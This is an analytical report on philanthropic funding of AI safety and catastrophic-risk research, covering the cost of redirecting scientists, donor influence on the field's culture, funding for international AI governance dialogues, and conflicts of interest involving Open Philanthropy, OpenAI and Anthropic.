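### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The most precise estimates come from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change subjects. Scientists usually propose their own ideas to the NIH, but the agency also issues calls for work on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers studied which scientists applied to 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009.

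He needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. Myers's online appendix describes an algorithm that compares two texts, such as a call for proposals and a scientist's earlier papers:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

The sum runs over every topic j, where f(j) is how often the topic appears in the whole literature and λ(j, x) grows with the number of times it appears in text x. The two square roots multiply to 1/f(j), so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts for 100 times as much. Two papers about the Zika virus are therefore close, while two papers that mention blood may not be.

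Myers assumed that scientists apply for funding when the expected gain outweighs the burden of changing direction. The expected gain depends on the money on offer and the number of rivals. Because the funding calls varied in how much they offered and how far they were from each scientist's past work, he could estimate how much extra money makes up for extra distance.

Getting scientists to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work took about four times as much expected funding. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000. Yet the move is small. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and working on a vaccine against the monkey relative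 of HIV. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30 per cent change of direction would cost about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides.

Equipment is part of the reason, since a single machine often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also know most about the problems they have already worked on, and many like their subject. The estimate may be somewhat high. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls for proposals to fill gaps in what they fund, and scientists may have left those gaps because the subjects looked dull or unpromising.

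Even a call for research on a new topic works largely by selecting scientists whose work is already close to it. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that scientists were far more likely to apply if the topic was similar to their own, and that the amount of money offered mattered much less. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile.

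Myers also checked what the winners did with their grants by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

### When the money runs out

Studies in Europe also find that researchers tend to return to their earlier interests. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new direction* (2024) compared holders of grants for set themes with similar scientists who had proposed their own subjects. Those with themed grants changed focus more, but both groups tended to go back to their earlier interests when the grants ended. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute in London, followed Norwegian and Swiss grant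 holders and also used open grants as the comparison. It concluded that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*.

Research on clean energy is more encouraging for funders. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, matched scientists who had won US government grants with others who had not. The winners' later papers moved closer to the subject of the grant than those of the matched group. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that tries to attract scientists from outside the field, and smaller for general calls. How a funder recruits therefore seems to matter as well as how much it pays, though scientists may still leave the subject when the grant ends.

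### From biomedicine to AI safety

Myers's cost estimates are probably too high for a field as young as AI safety. Technical researchers need computing time, which is easier to redirect than specialised laboratory equipment, and many are at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant for the project that became MATS came to at most $50,000 for each of the first five fellows, one-eightieth of the $4 million that Myers estimated for a 30 per cent change. This comparison understates the cost of adding a newcomer, because a fellow then needs a salary for years. Still, it suggests that a funder can change a young field more cheaply by bringing in newcomers than by persuading professors to switch topics.

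Coefficient Giving is now trying to attract established researchers too. If mathematicians cost as much to redirect as biomedical researchers, its $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute would be enough to persuade two or three of them to change direction by 30 per cent. Mathematicians may cost less because they have no machines to replace, though they have spent just as long specialising.

It is hard to tell whether training money brings new researchers into a field or pays people who would have joined anyway. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, Dugoua (2025) studies this problem in energy by relating US Department of Energy research funding to the number of PhD dissertations on energy technology between 1980 and 2020. An equivalent study of AI safety would need to follow rejected applicants as well as fellows. Most MATS alumni work in the field, but the most motivated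 might have entered it without the program.

A shortage of other employers adds to a funder's power. A biologist who dislikes every call for proposals can still send the NIH an idea of their own. A philosopher who studies human extinction has few donors to choose from, and so has more reason to avoid annoying them. Technical researchers have more options because AI companies hire them, although a company has its own reasons to prefer some subjects.

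There is some evidence that funders can influence even work they did not pay for. *Science under threat* (2026), a study of economists during the recent political pressure on American research funding, found that they responded to the pressure even in work the National Science Foundation had not funded, which it attributes to self-censorship. Private donors rarely threaten researchers so openly, so the effect on those who study catastrophic risk is probably weaker, but these researchers too may think about who will pay for their next project.

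When researchers agree with their funders, the funding may have influenced them, or the funders may have chosen researchers who already agreed. Gizmodo's *How Oil and Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research* describes a comparison of university centres for energy policy. Centres funded by fossil-fuel companies wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres less dependent on that funding preferred renewables. Either explanation could account for this pattern, and for any similar agreement between AI safety researchers and their funders.

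### The culture of AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, looked at how the field's ideas spread. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. They traced how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and then examined four mechanisms:

- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
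- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

Career advice helps recruit newcomers, and a prize directs attention to the sponsor's chosen problem. Forecasts can influence people who never seek advice or compete for a prize, because a prediction that advanced AI will arrive in five years makes a 20-year research plan look pointless. This is a persuasive account of how a small community could pass on its assumptions as it grows. But it describes only one community and doesn't compare it with a field that grew up without such donors, so it can't show how much of the culture is due to money.

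Campos and Schiff also give a narrative account based on published sources, with no interviews or sample of their own. They repeat a criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and trace it partly to the rationalists, a community that formed around the blog LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That culture is older than the large grants, since the institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy started its AI programme.

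Open Philanthropy's money seems to have strengthened one side of an existing disagreement about AI safety. The older group around Yudkowsky thought AI would improve suddenly and that making it safe was extremely hard. From 2015, influence moved to people who expected more gradual progress and thought researchers could learn by experimenting on existing systems. Campos and Schiff name Holden Karnofsky as one of three central figures in this change, with the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million for training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. Campos and Schiff think the importance of this money is hard to exaggerate, because it let the funder express its views through so many channels at once.

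They also describe a practical problem that makes choosing people especially important. When the field began, it had no degree courses and few researchers with a record of success, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence. They could easily treat a shared way of thinking as a sign of good judgement.

Outside checks were also weak. Many researchers published on forums without formal peer review, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building its own intellectual world, the field got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. This helped a new subject, since a conventional department might have rejected the early work for the wrong reasons. But it left fewer people who had the standing to object and whose income didn't come from the field's funders.

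No survey, interview study or publication count from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated the four routes in this field. Campos and Schiff call for interviews and historical research.

### Cremer and Kemp's case against a few like-minded donors

The best-known criticism, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), came from inside the field and attacked the dominant way of studying existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded.

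Cremer and Kemp call the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the beliefs that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future matter most. Someone who accepts all three will count a failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, even if people live contentedly on Earth for another billion years. Cremer and Kemp think few people alive today would agree.

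They argue that this minority view appeals to the field's main donors, who are mostly technology billionaires and millionaires, some of whom also have advisory roles. The main research centres are concentrated at Oxford and Cambridge and around San Francisco, and their scholars advise governments on dangers that affect everyone. If these scholars and their donors share blind spots, nobody in the process is likely to notice, and the public has no chance to object.

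As evidence that one framework dominates, Cremer and Kemp point out that two of Nick Bostrom's papers together had 1,046 citations in May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose another framework had 24. They admit the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and the other in 2018, so a fairer measure is citations per paper per year, which gives about 39 against 8. Bostrom's lead is still large on this measure, but it is about five to one instead of 44 to one. Citations also don't show why a view is popular.

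Cremer and Kemp want the field to include researchers with more varied backgrounds and moral views, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge its policy proposals. They cite work suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a more uniform group whose members are individually better judges. But people not yet born cannot sit in an assembly, and their interests are a large part of the case for preventing extinction. Assemblies might also reject the long shots that hits-based giving is meant to support.

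Most of the evidence that donors discourage criticism comes from *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's account of writing a paper with Kemp. The published paper was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. She reports that some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication, mainly because they feared offending funders, and that others thanked her privately but did not want to be named. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She wrote of the fear that Open Philanthropy would cut off critics, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

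This is first-hand evidence that people feared losing funding, but it comes from one case and the other people involved are unnamed. It does not show that a funder punished anyone. Even a mistaken fear could narrow research, because a scholar who expects to lose a grant will stay quiet.

### Three replies

Funders replied in the same discussion. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, offered to pay for critical work on its ideas, and the head of EA Funds, a grantmaker in the movement, was interested in doing the same. Another person replied that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Cremer and Kemp (2024) still published a version of the paper as a chapter in an academic book.

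These promises have some value because anyone can hold the funders to them. They are less reassuring to individual applicants, because a critic whose application is rejected without explanation cannot tell whether the criticism counted against them and may reasonably suspect that it did.

Some readers explained the hostility more simply, saying that the paper covered too much and asserted more than it argued. Funders are entitled in principle to stop paying for consistently bad arguments, as one of these readers added, but the same reader acknowledged that the people judging a criticism usually hold the view it attacks. MacArthur had an easier task when it paid for research that questioned nuclear deterrence, because those critics were attacking governments' policies and not the foundation's own.

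Defenders can also say that funders follow researchers, as when researchers influenced Karnofsky's change of mind about AI risk. Open Philanthropy then influenced research in turn, because it could fund work on the ideas that had persuaded it with far more money than rival ideas had.

The donors' views also changed. Cremer and Kemp complained that leading texts dismissed the option of stopping a dangerous technology. They suspected that scholars wanted AI too much to consider stopping it, since many of the same people accepted bans on risky biological research. Less than two years later, the Future of Life Institute, which they had listed as a recipient of billionaires' money, called for a pause in AI training, and Tallinn supported a cap on computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology donors would keep such proposals out of the field.

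The last reply is that without these donors there would be hardly any field to narrow. This is largely true, since the few organisations that existed in 2014 were tiny, but it doesn't address Cremer and Kemp's criticism, because they do not say that the donors should have withheld their money. Researchers whose field owes its existence to a few donors also have more reason than most to worry about those donors' mistakes.

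### AI against climate change

Cremer and Kemp's argument can be checked against one of their own examples, that existential-risk researchers prioritize AI over climate change and societal collapse. They blame this on the way researchers compare risks. If the test is whether a single hazard could kill everyone, AI ranks high because nobody can yet rule out the scenarios in which it does, while decades of data limit what anyone can claim about the climate. Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the greatest risk of the next century, calls the case for that risk the most speculative in his book.

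They would instead ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how fragile societies are. Suppose countries cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and a nuclear war then stops the spraying for years. Temperatures would jump just as the survivors were struggling to grow food. The combination could be far worse than either the war or the end of the spraying alone, even if neither would be enough to end civilisation. A field that took this approach would probably employ more climate scientists and more historians who study societal collapse.

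The preference for AI mostly came before the donors' money, which suggests that donors didn't cause it. Yudkowsky's institute, which had a few private donors, was worried about AI by 2005, and Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* before Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area. As late as 2014, Alexander Berger ranked AI below geoengineering, a climate subject. The large grants widened an existing lead. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to AI by December 2021, some of it unrelated to existential risk, and $37 million to work on global catastrophic risks in general.

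Donors who favor neglected causes might choose AI over climate change even if they thought the two equally dangerous, because climate change already receives much more philanthropic money. This reason is weaker when the alternative is research on whether warming could make whole societies collapse. Most climate philanthropy goes to preventing warming, so this research may also be neglected by the donors' own criteria.

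The complaint that AI risk research is speculative is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2021, because researchers can now run experiments on much more capable AI systems. So part of the continuing shift towards AI probably reflects what people have learned, and some of it would have happened whoever the donors were.

The best evidence that a funder's choice mattered is Open Philanthropy's decision to build up the field of AI risk but not geoengineering. The decision could have gone the other way, since few people worked on either in 2015. Open Philanthropy treated the shortage as a reason to act only in AI risk, and spent the following years paying to train people for that field.

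## Is global governance neglected by funders?

Open Philanthropy could have built up work on global governance, Laszlo Szombatfalvy's top priority, as it did with AI safety. People who call global governance neglected may mean that it gets a small share of the money for catastrophic risks, that it gets too little for its importance, or that more private money would do a lot of good. These claims need different evidence. For example, extra money for an agreement that no government will sign would be wasted, even if the agreement were very important and got almost nothing from donors.

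Whether global governance is neglected also depends on what kind a donor has in mind. The New Shape Prize was mostly about remaking general institutions such as the UN. A narrow agreement on one technology, such as a ban on nuclear tests, needs fewer governments and takes less power from each. The failure of plans for a world parliament is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States and China could agree to keep AI out of nuclear command, and such an agreement would not make a world parliament much more likely.

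### How small is the share?

Nobody appears to have counted how much catastrophic-risk funding goes to international governance. The nearest count covers a wider field, peace and security, and uses data from 2017. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) found that the field received 1.2 per cent of the nearly $33 billion that 1,000 of the largest US foundations gave that year. When it included more funders, it found that 330 foundations had made 2,162 peace and security grants worth $435.4 million. Only $3.2 million (0.7 per cent) of this went to work on international and regional institutions, and $0.7 million went to peace negotiations.

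Those two categories are too narrow, because a grant for an arms treaty might appear under nuclear issues ($48.1 million) or under national security, foreign policy and diplomacy (about $27 million). The four categories total $79 million, or 18 per cent. That figure is too high, because some of the money paid for purely national work and some grants appear in more than one category. The MacArthur Foundation, then the fourth-largest funder in the index, has since left the nuclear field.

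Donors also seem to prefer work inside countries. In a survey of funders reported by Giving Compass, 30.9 per cent said that supporting stable societies, including democratic institutions and the rule of law, was central to their work. Only 11.4 per cent said the same of preventing conflict, and 9.4 per cent of resolving it.

Of the eight AI funders with the largest forecasts for 2026, only the Astralis Foundation has cooperation between countries listed as an aim in its Manifund profile. It accounts for $100 million of the eight funders' combined $1.8 billion, or just under 6 per cent. This is a crude measure of funding for global governance, because Astralis also funds AI safety work within Europe, and some of the other seven make international grants that aren't in their profiles.

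Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to one kind of governance work, unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. These talks cover nuclear and biological weapons as well as AI, yet they receive less than 1 per cent of the roughly $566 million that went to AI safety in 2025. The estimate may be too low, because Founders Pledge raises money for such talks and so has a reason to stress the gap, and because talks funded as part of a larger grant are hard to count. But even ten times the highest figure would equal only 7 per cent of AI safety funding.

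So the first claim is almost certainly true, although the exact share is unknown.

### The donors who do pay for it

Founders Pledge is the clearest exception. It funds backchannel diplomacy, or unofficial talks between people with some influence with rival governments. Diplomats call their own formal meetings "track 1". "Track 2" dialogues are between experts from outside government, such as scholars and retired officers. In "track 1.5" dialogues, some serving officials join them.

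According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the organisation's wider programme on catastrophic risks took in $10.8 million in 2025 and supported 15 grantees. Seven of the ten grants it names count as international governance, defined here as grants whose stated purpose is to help people from different countries talk, negotiate or keep an agreement. Six of these support dialogues, and the seventh adds AI to a course for arms control negotiators. An eighth grant, for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, could also count. The other two went to AI journalism and to an American think tank's work on AI and biosecurity. The ten may not be typical of the whole programme, but seven in ten is a much higher share than in the field at large.

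One grantee, the Pacific Forum, runs talks between American and Chinese experts on nuclear strategy. With money from Founders Pledge, it brought them together in person for the first time in five years. In 2025 it received a further grant to start talks that include Russia.

In 2024 Founders Pledge also worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to design a forum for the organisers of such talks, the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks. Policymakers had complained that they couldn't see what the dialogues were doing. Leading Chinese AI experts were being invited to several meetings on similar subjects, while nobody was covering other subjects. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes twice-yearly meetings in Washington that bring together the organisers of American dialogues with China, Russia and India, the dialogues' funders,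 and officials from bodies such as the State Department and the National Security Council. Participants compare what they have heard, within each dialogue's confidentiality rules, and agree who should cover what next.

Some grants that sound international are mostly national. The Founders Pledge fund and six of its members gave $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, an "international advocacy organization". Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* lists Global Shield's early achievements as a summit with members of Congress about an American law and a new review of how the US government would keep working in a disaster.

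The largest single offer came from the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, which set aside about $10 million in 2026 for work on how "middle powers" can help make AI safer. These include countries such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and blocs such as the EU. In Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the funders accept that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China. But other countries make essential parts of the chip supply chain, can test models independently, and could serve as neutral inspectors if those two countries reached an agreement. The funders point to the EU's AI Act; Britain's AI Safety Institute, which other countries copied; and a list of research priorities that Singapore drew up with researchers from the United States and China.

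Most of the grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The call closed on 23 October, and Astralis expected to decide within eight weeks. Only part of the money is likely to go to global governance. One of the call's five headings is about helping the great powers to coordinate, but another is about building leverage, which a country can gain without making any agreement more likely.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, also invited international work. One of its six subjects was finding ways to reach broad multilateral governance and improve cooperation between leading states. The others were technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, law and strategic analysis. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year, which is large by the standards of unofficial diplomacy. Coefficient Giving does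 not seem to have published a breakdown of funding by subject, so the share for international work is unclear.

Under its old name, it had already supported the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that promotes international cooperation on governing frontier AI. The grant came to about $730,000 a year, according to the funder's records as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. That amount is 0.4 per cent of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024. Astralis also supports the institute.

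Two other donors are the Packard Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. Packard's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from around the world discuss how to reduce AI risks. The Future of Life Institute held a competition for designs of global AI institutions. It offered $15,000 per award, according to Granted AI, so the six winners would have received $90,000 in total.

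| Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Simon Institute, 2024 | $1.46 million over two years |
| Packard Foundation | International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2025 and 2026 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks | $429,000 |
| Founders Pledge and other donors | Carnegie Endowment, on US–China competition in AI | $300,000 |
| Founders Pledge | Pacific Forum's talks with China and Russia, 2025 | $250,000 |
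| Future of Life Institute | Designs for global AI institutions, 2024 | $90,000 |

These total about $3 million. The middle-powers call is worth more than three times that, but only about 0.5% of the AI safety funding forecast for 2026.

### Too little for its importance?

A small share of funding could be right for global governance, because how much international agreement matters depends on the risk. One country with a good enough spacecraft could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating smallpox took every country, because the virus could have spread again from any place that still had it. Economists call asteroid defence a "best-shot" public good, since the best effort decides the result, and smallpox eradication a "weakest-link" one.

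Engineered pandemics are close to the weakest-link case, because a virus released in one country can reach all the others. AI is harder to classify. It would also be a weakest-link case if a single careless developer could build a system that escaped human control. But only a few companies, most of them in two countries, can currently build the most capable systems, so an agreement between those two countries might cover most of the danger for some years. In either case, better safety methods won't help much if a race leads someone not to use them.

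The three-factor formula can test whether funding is balanced between unofficial diplomacy and AI safety, assuming each doubling of spending on a given problem does about the same amount of good. Doubling spending on unofficial diplomacy would cost $4 million at most, while doubling AI safety funding would have cost $566 million in 2025. The two budgets are balanced only if doubling AI safety funding does about 140 times as much good as doubling diplomacy funding. A funder who thinks it does 50 times as much good should still move some money into diplomacy.

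The assumption behind this result may fail for very small budgets. If only a few dozen people in Beijing are both well informed and free to talk, a second round of meetings with them may add little to the first.

Government funding also matters, because a problem that states already pay for is less neglected than private grants suggest. The Berlin think tank GPPi's *Peace & Security Aid in Crisis* (2025) found that governments' aid for dealing with conflict fell by 17 per cent, or $871 million, between 2018 and 2023. That implies about $4.3 billion remained in 2023, nearly ten times what foundations gave to peace and security in 2017. But this is development aid, mostly for conflicts in poorer countries, and very little is likely to pay for talks between the United States and China.

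The second claim is therefore plausible for talks and agreements on AI, though it rests on a judgement about how much good they do. It is harder to defend for UN reform, because the UN already receives tens of billions of dollars a year and has the attention of every foreign ministry.

### Why donors hold back

Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* attributes politicians' neglect of the future to election cycles, a short media cycle and polarisation, among other causes. But its researchers found it "very challenging to establish the value of broad improvements to political institutions". They did not know how much harm short-term politics does in the long run, or how far reforms would change policy. Their doubt about general reform applies less to talks on a single weapon or technology, which Founders Pledge supports.

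Results are also hard to measure. Alex Toma, who runs the Peace and Security Funders Group, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the field gets little money because the work takes years and seldom produces clear numbers. Secrecy is a further problem for unofficial diplomacy, because a donor who pays for a meeting may never be able to tell anyone what it achieved. Before American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024 to discuss military AI, two participants spoke to DefenseScoop (2024) on condition that it published nothing until the meeting was over.

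Founders Pledge has offered two more explanations. It says it fills gaps where the largest funders are too slow or "too politically constrained". Its report on nuclear risk also says one possible reason for a gap in that field is that funders and think tanks follow governments' interests. Both explanations are believable, but Founders Pledge is a smaller funder competing for donations, so it is not the most reliable source on its rivals' motives.

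The idea that donors concentrate on Washington and London is mostly inferred from where their grantees work. Jaan Tallinn's remark that he funded people around San Francisco and Oxford because those were the people he could find gives it some support. A donor who wants a law passed soon will also find one capital easier to deal with than fifty.

Limits on lobbying are a weaker explanation. American private foundations face a heavy tax on money they spend on lobbying, which could deter them from funding treaty campaigns. But they can pay for research, conferences and expert dialogues, so the law can't explain why dialogues get so little. No major funder in this field is known to have cited the lobbying limits as a reason.

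Rivalry between the great powers can be an obstacle to funding or a reason for it. Because of its rule on adversarial countries, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can pay for the American side of a dialogue with China but presumably not the Chinese side. Founders Pledge treats the rivalry as the main reason to give, since unofficial talks are most useful when official ones have stopped.

### What money can buy

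The case for more funding starts with mistrust between rival states. A state that can't tell whether its neighbour's weapons are defensive may assume the worst and arm itself, which alarms the neighbour. Founders Pledge gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States gave up such weapons and joined the treaty that bans them, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that Soviet officials took American defensive research as a sign of a hidden weapons programme. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

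Regular contact between scientists might have corrected the mistake, though Soviet leaders could also have dismissed what the Americans told them. Founders Pledge thinks the talks can be useful even if participants don't trust each other. An observer can learn from who attends, who defers to whom, and whether a scientist who worries about safety gets a respectful hearing. Analysts can then check what they heard in several dialogues against satellite images or trade data.

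Experts outside government can also solve technical problems for diplomats. In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell secret tests from earthquakes, and the Soviets objected. Scientists from both sides, who met through the Pugwash conferences, suggested sealed "black box" seismic detectors instead. The governments never used the boxes, but President Kennedy's science adviser credited Pugwash with a breakthrough, and the talks eventually led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

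This is a real success for a narrow agreement, but people remember it and have forgotten many other meetings. Most evidence for hits-based giving has the same weakness. Founders Pledge acknowledges this and presents its account as a set of ways that dialogues could work, not as proof that they do.

Dialogues on advanced AI can also do harm. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own country's systems can do. Organisers can reduce these risks by choosing subjects carefully, though the safest subjects may not be the most useful.

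Some evidence suggests that money is not the only constraint. If the same Chinese experts already receive several invitations, a new dialogue may compete for their time. An extra $10 million a year would pay for 40 more dialogues at $250,000 each, but there are probably too few experts to attend them all. Founders Pledge's own catastrophic-risk fund reported $5.1 million in contributions and $2.1 million in grants for a period around 2024. It may have been saving the rest for later, but these figures don't suggest that it had run out of money.

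New money might be better spent keeping existing groups going for longer. Founders Pledge recommends supporting the same participants for several years, and defends paying for business-class flights and good hotels. Nearly every organiser and participant it interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person, and some said the real progress happened at the bar. People who attend such meetings benefit from this advice, but the reasoning is sensible, because Chinese delegates often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely afterwards.

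### What only governments can give

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the limits of private funding. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the convention's meetings, notes that people often call the convention weak because it has no formal verification system and little institutional structure, but credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared. A working group of member states has been trying to strengthen the convention. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the group's August session ended with a brief procedural report and a draft text still under revision.

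A foundation could pay for research on verification or for delegates' flights, but it can't make a government accept inspectors. Donors could do more to help countries carry out the existing Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the convention's small support unit depends on member states' contributions and has been seeking voluntary funding for work in Africa, where several countries have asked for help. The sums are within a foundation's reach. Through *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, the Canadian government is paying 4.5 million Canadian dollars over about three years for legal advice, training and outreach in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

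Private donors could not make up for a large-scale withdrawal of government funding. Between 2018 and 2023, conflict aid fell by twice the total of all foundation grants for peace and security in 2017. Governments have cut more since then. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Peace & Security Aid in Crisis* (2025) warned that worldwide peace and security aid in 2025 could be 34 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2023, partly because the Trump administration had dismantled the American aid agency USAID.

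So the third claim is partly right for narrow agreements. A few million dollars more a year could keep useful talks going, prepare technical solutions for when governments want them, and help poorer countries carry out treaties they have signed. Whether any of this will lead to an agreement on AI depends mostly on the US and Chinese governments.

The case for more private money is much weaker for UN reform, because supporters of reform already have detailed designs and lack only the consent of the states that would lose power. A donor could fund more campaigns like Together First, but there is little evidence so far that such campaigns can persuade a permanent Security Council member.

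## Conflicts of interest and political influence

Foundations cannot sign treaties or decide when a company releases an AI model, so some have paid for influence with the people who can. Open Philanthropy gained a seat on an AI company's board through its funding and later helped to place advisers in Congress. People who made fortunes from AI companies are also now becoming some of the field's richest donors. Disclosures and company filings show who had ties to whom and what they promised, but seldom whether those ties changed a decision.

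### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The grant came with no shares. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a more ambitious proposal, under which Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and good basic research.

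The size of the grant rested on the argument that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, an organisation building it would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than six years after the grant supports this part of the reasoning.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable partners largely on the views of its technical advisers, but it did not name the advisers it relied on, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's own staff helped to recommend OpenAI.

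The disclosure shows that Open Philanthropy knew about these ties and was willing to publish them, but not whether it would have made the grant without them. The friendships may even have counted in the grant's favor, because Open Philanthropy expected existing relationships between the two staffs to help them communicate.

### What the $30 million bought

Critics have accused Open Philanthropy of speeding up the technology it feared. Hoffman (2017) made a different complaint in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, soon after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was announced. He thought the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

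The money probably mattered more than Hoffman assumed. OpenAI started with pledges of $1 billion but later said it had raised only about $130 million in donations, and $30 million is nearly a quarter of that. Even so, the direct effect on the pace of AI was probably small, because OpenAI already employed leading researchers and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The effect of the endorsement is harder to estimate. It may have reassured researchers who worried about AI risk and were deciding whether to work at OpenAI, and some of the people OpenAI hired presumably made its models more capable.

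There is little public evidence of how much influence the board seat gave Open Philanthropy. It planned a thorough review at the end of the three years to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but does not appear to have published one. A director's influence is hard to trace because much of it consists of raising subjects in private meetings.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. Open Philanthropy's grant had ended by then and had not given her the position, but the episode suggests that a board seat carries less influence than its formal powers imply when staff and investors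 oppose the board's decision.

### Fortunes in AI shares

By 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, joined the company in 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in 2021, Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic Ventures, then under its original name. So the people behind four of the main funders of AI safety invested in a company that their grantees might have to criticise.

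Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels through which some of this wealth may reach charity. The OpenAI Foundation holds another pool of AI wealth. The Anthropic figures below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

| Pool | Approximate value | Who decides | Limits |
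|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | A company that Anthropic owns | No timetable for giving |
| Staff pledges and Anthropic's match | $70 billion | Individual employees | Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | $118 billion | Each of the seven | Revocable; some shares locked for up to a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation's board | Nearly all of it is a claim on one company |

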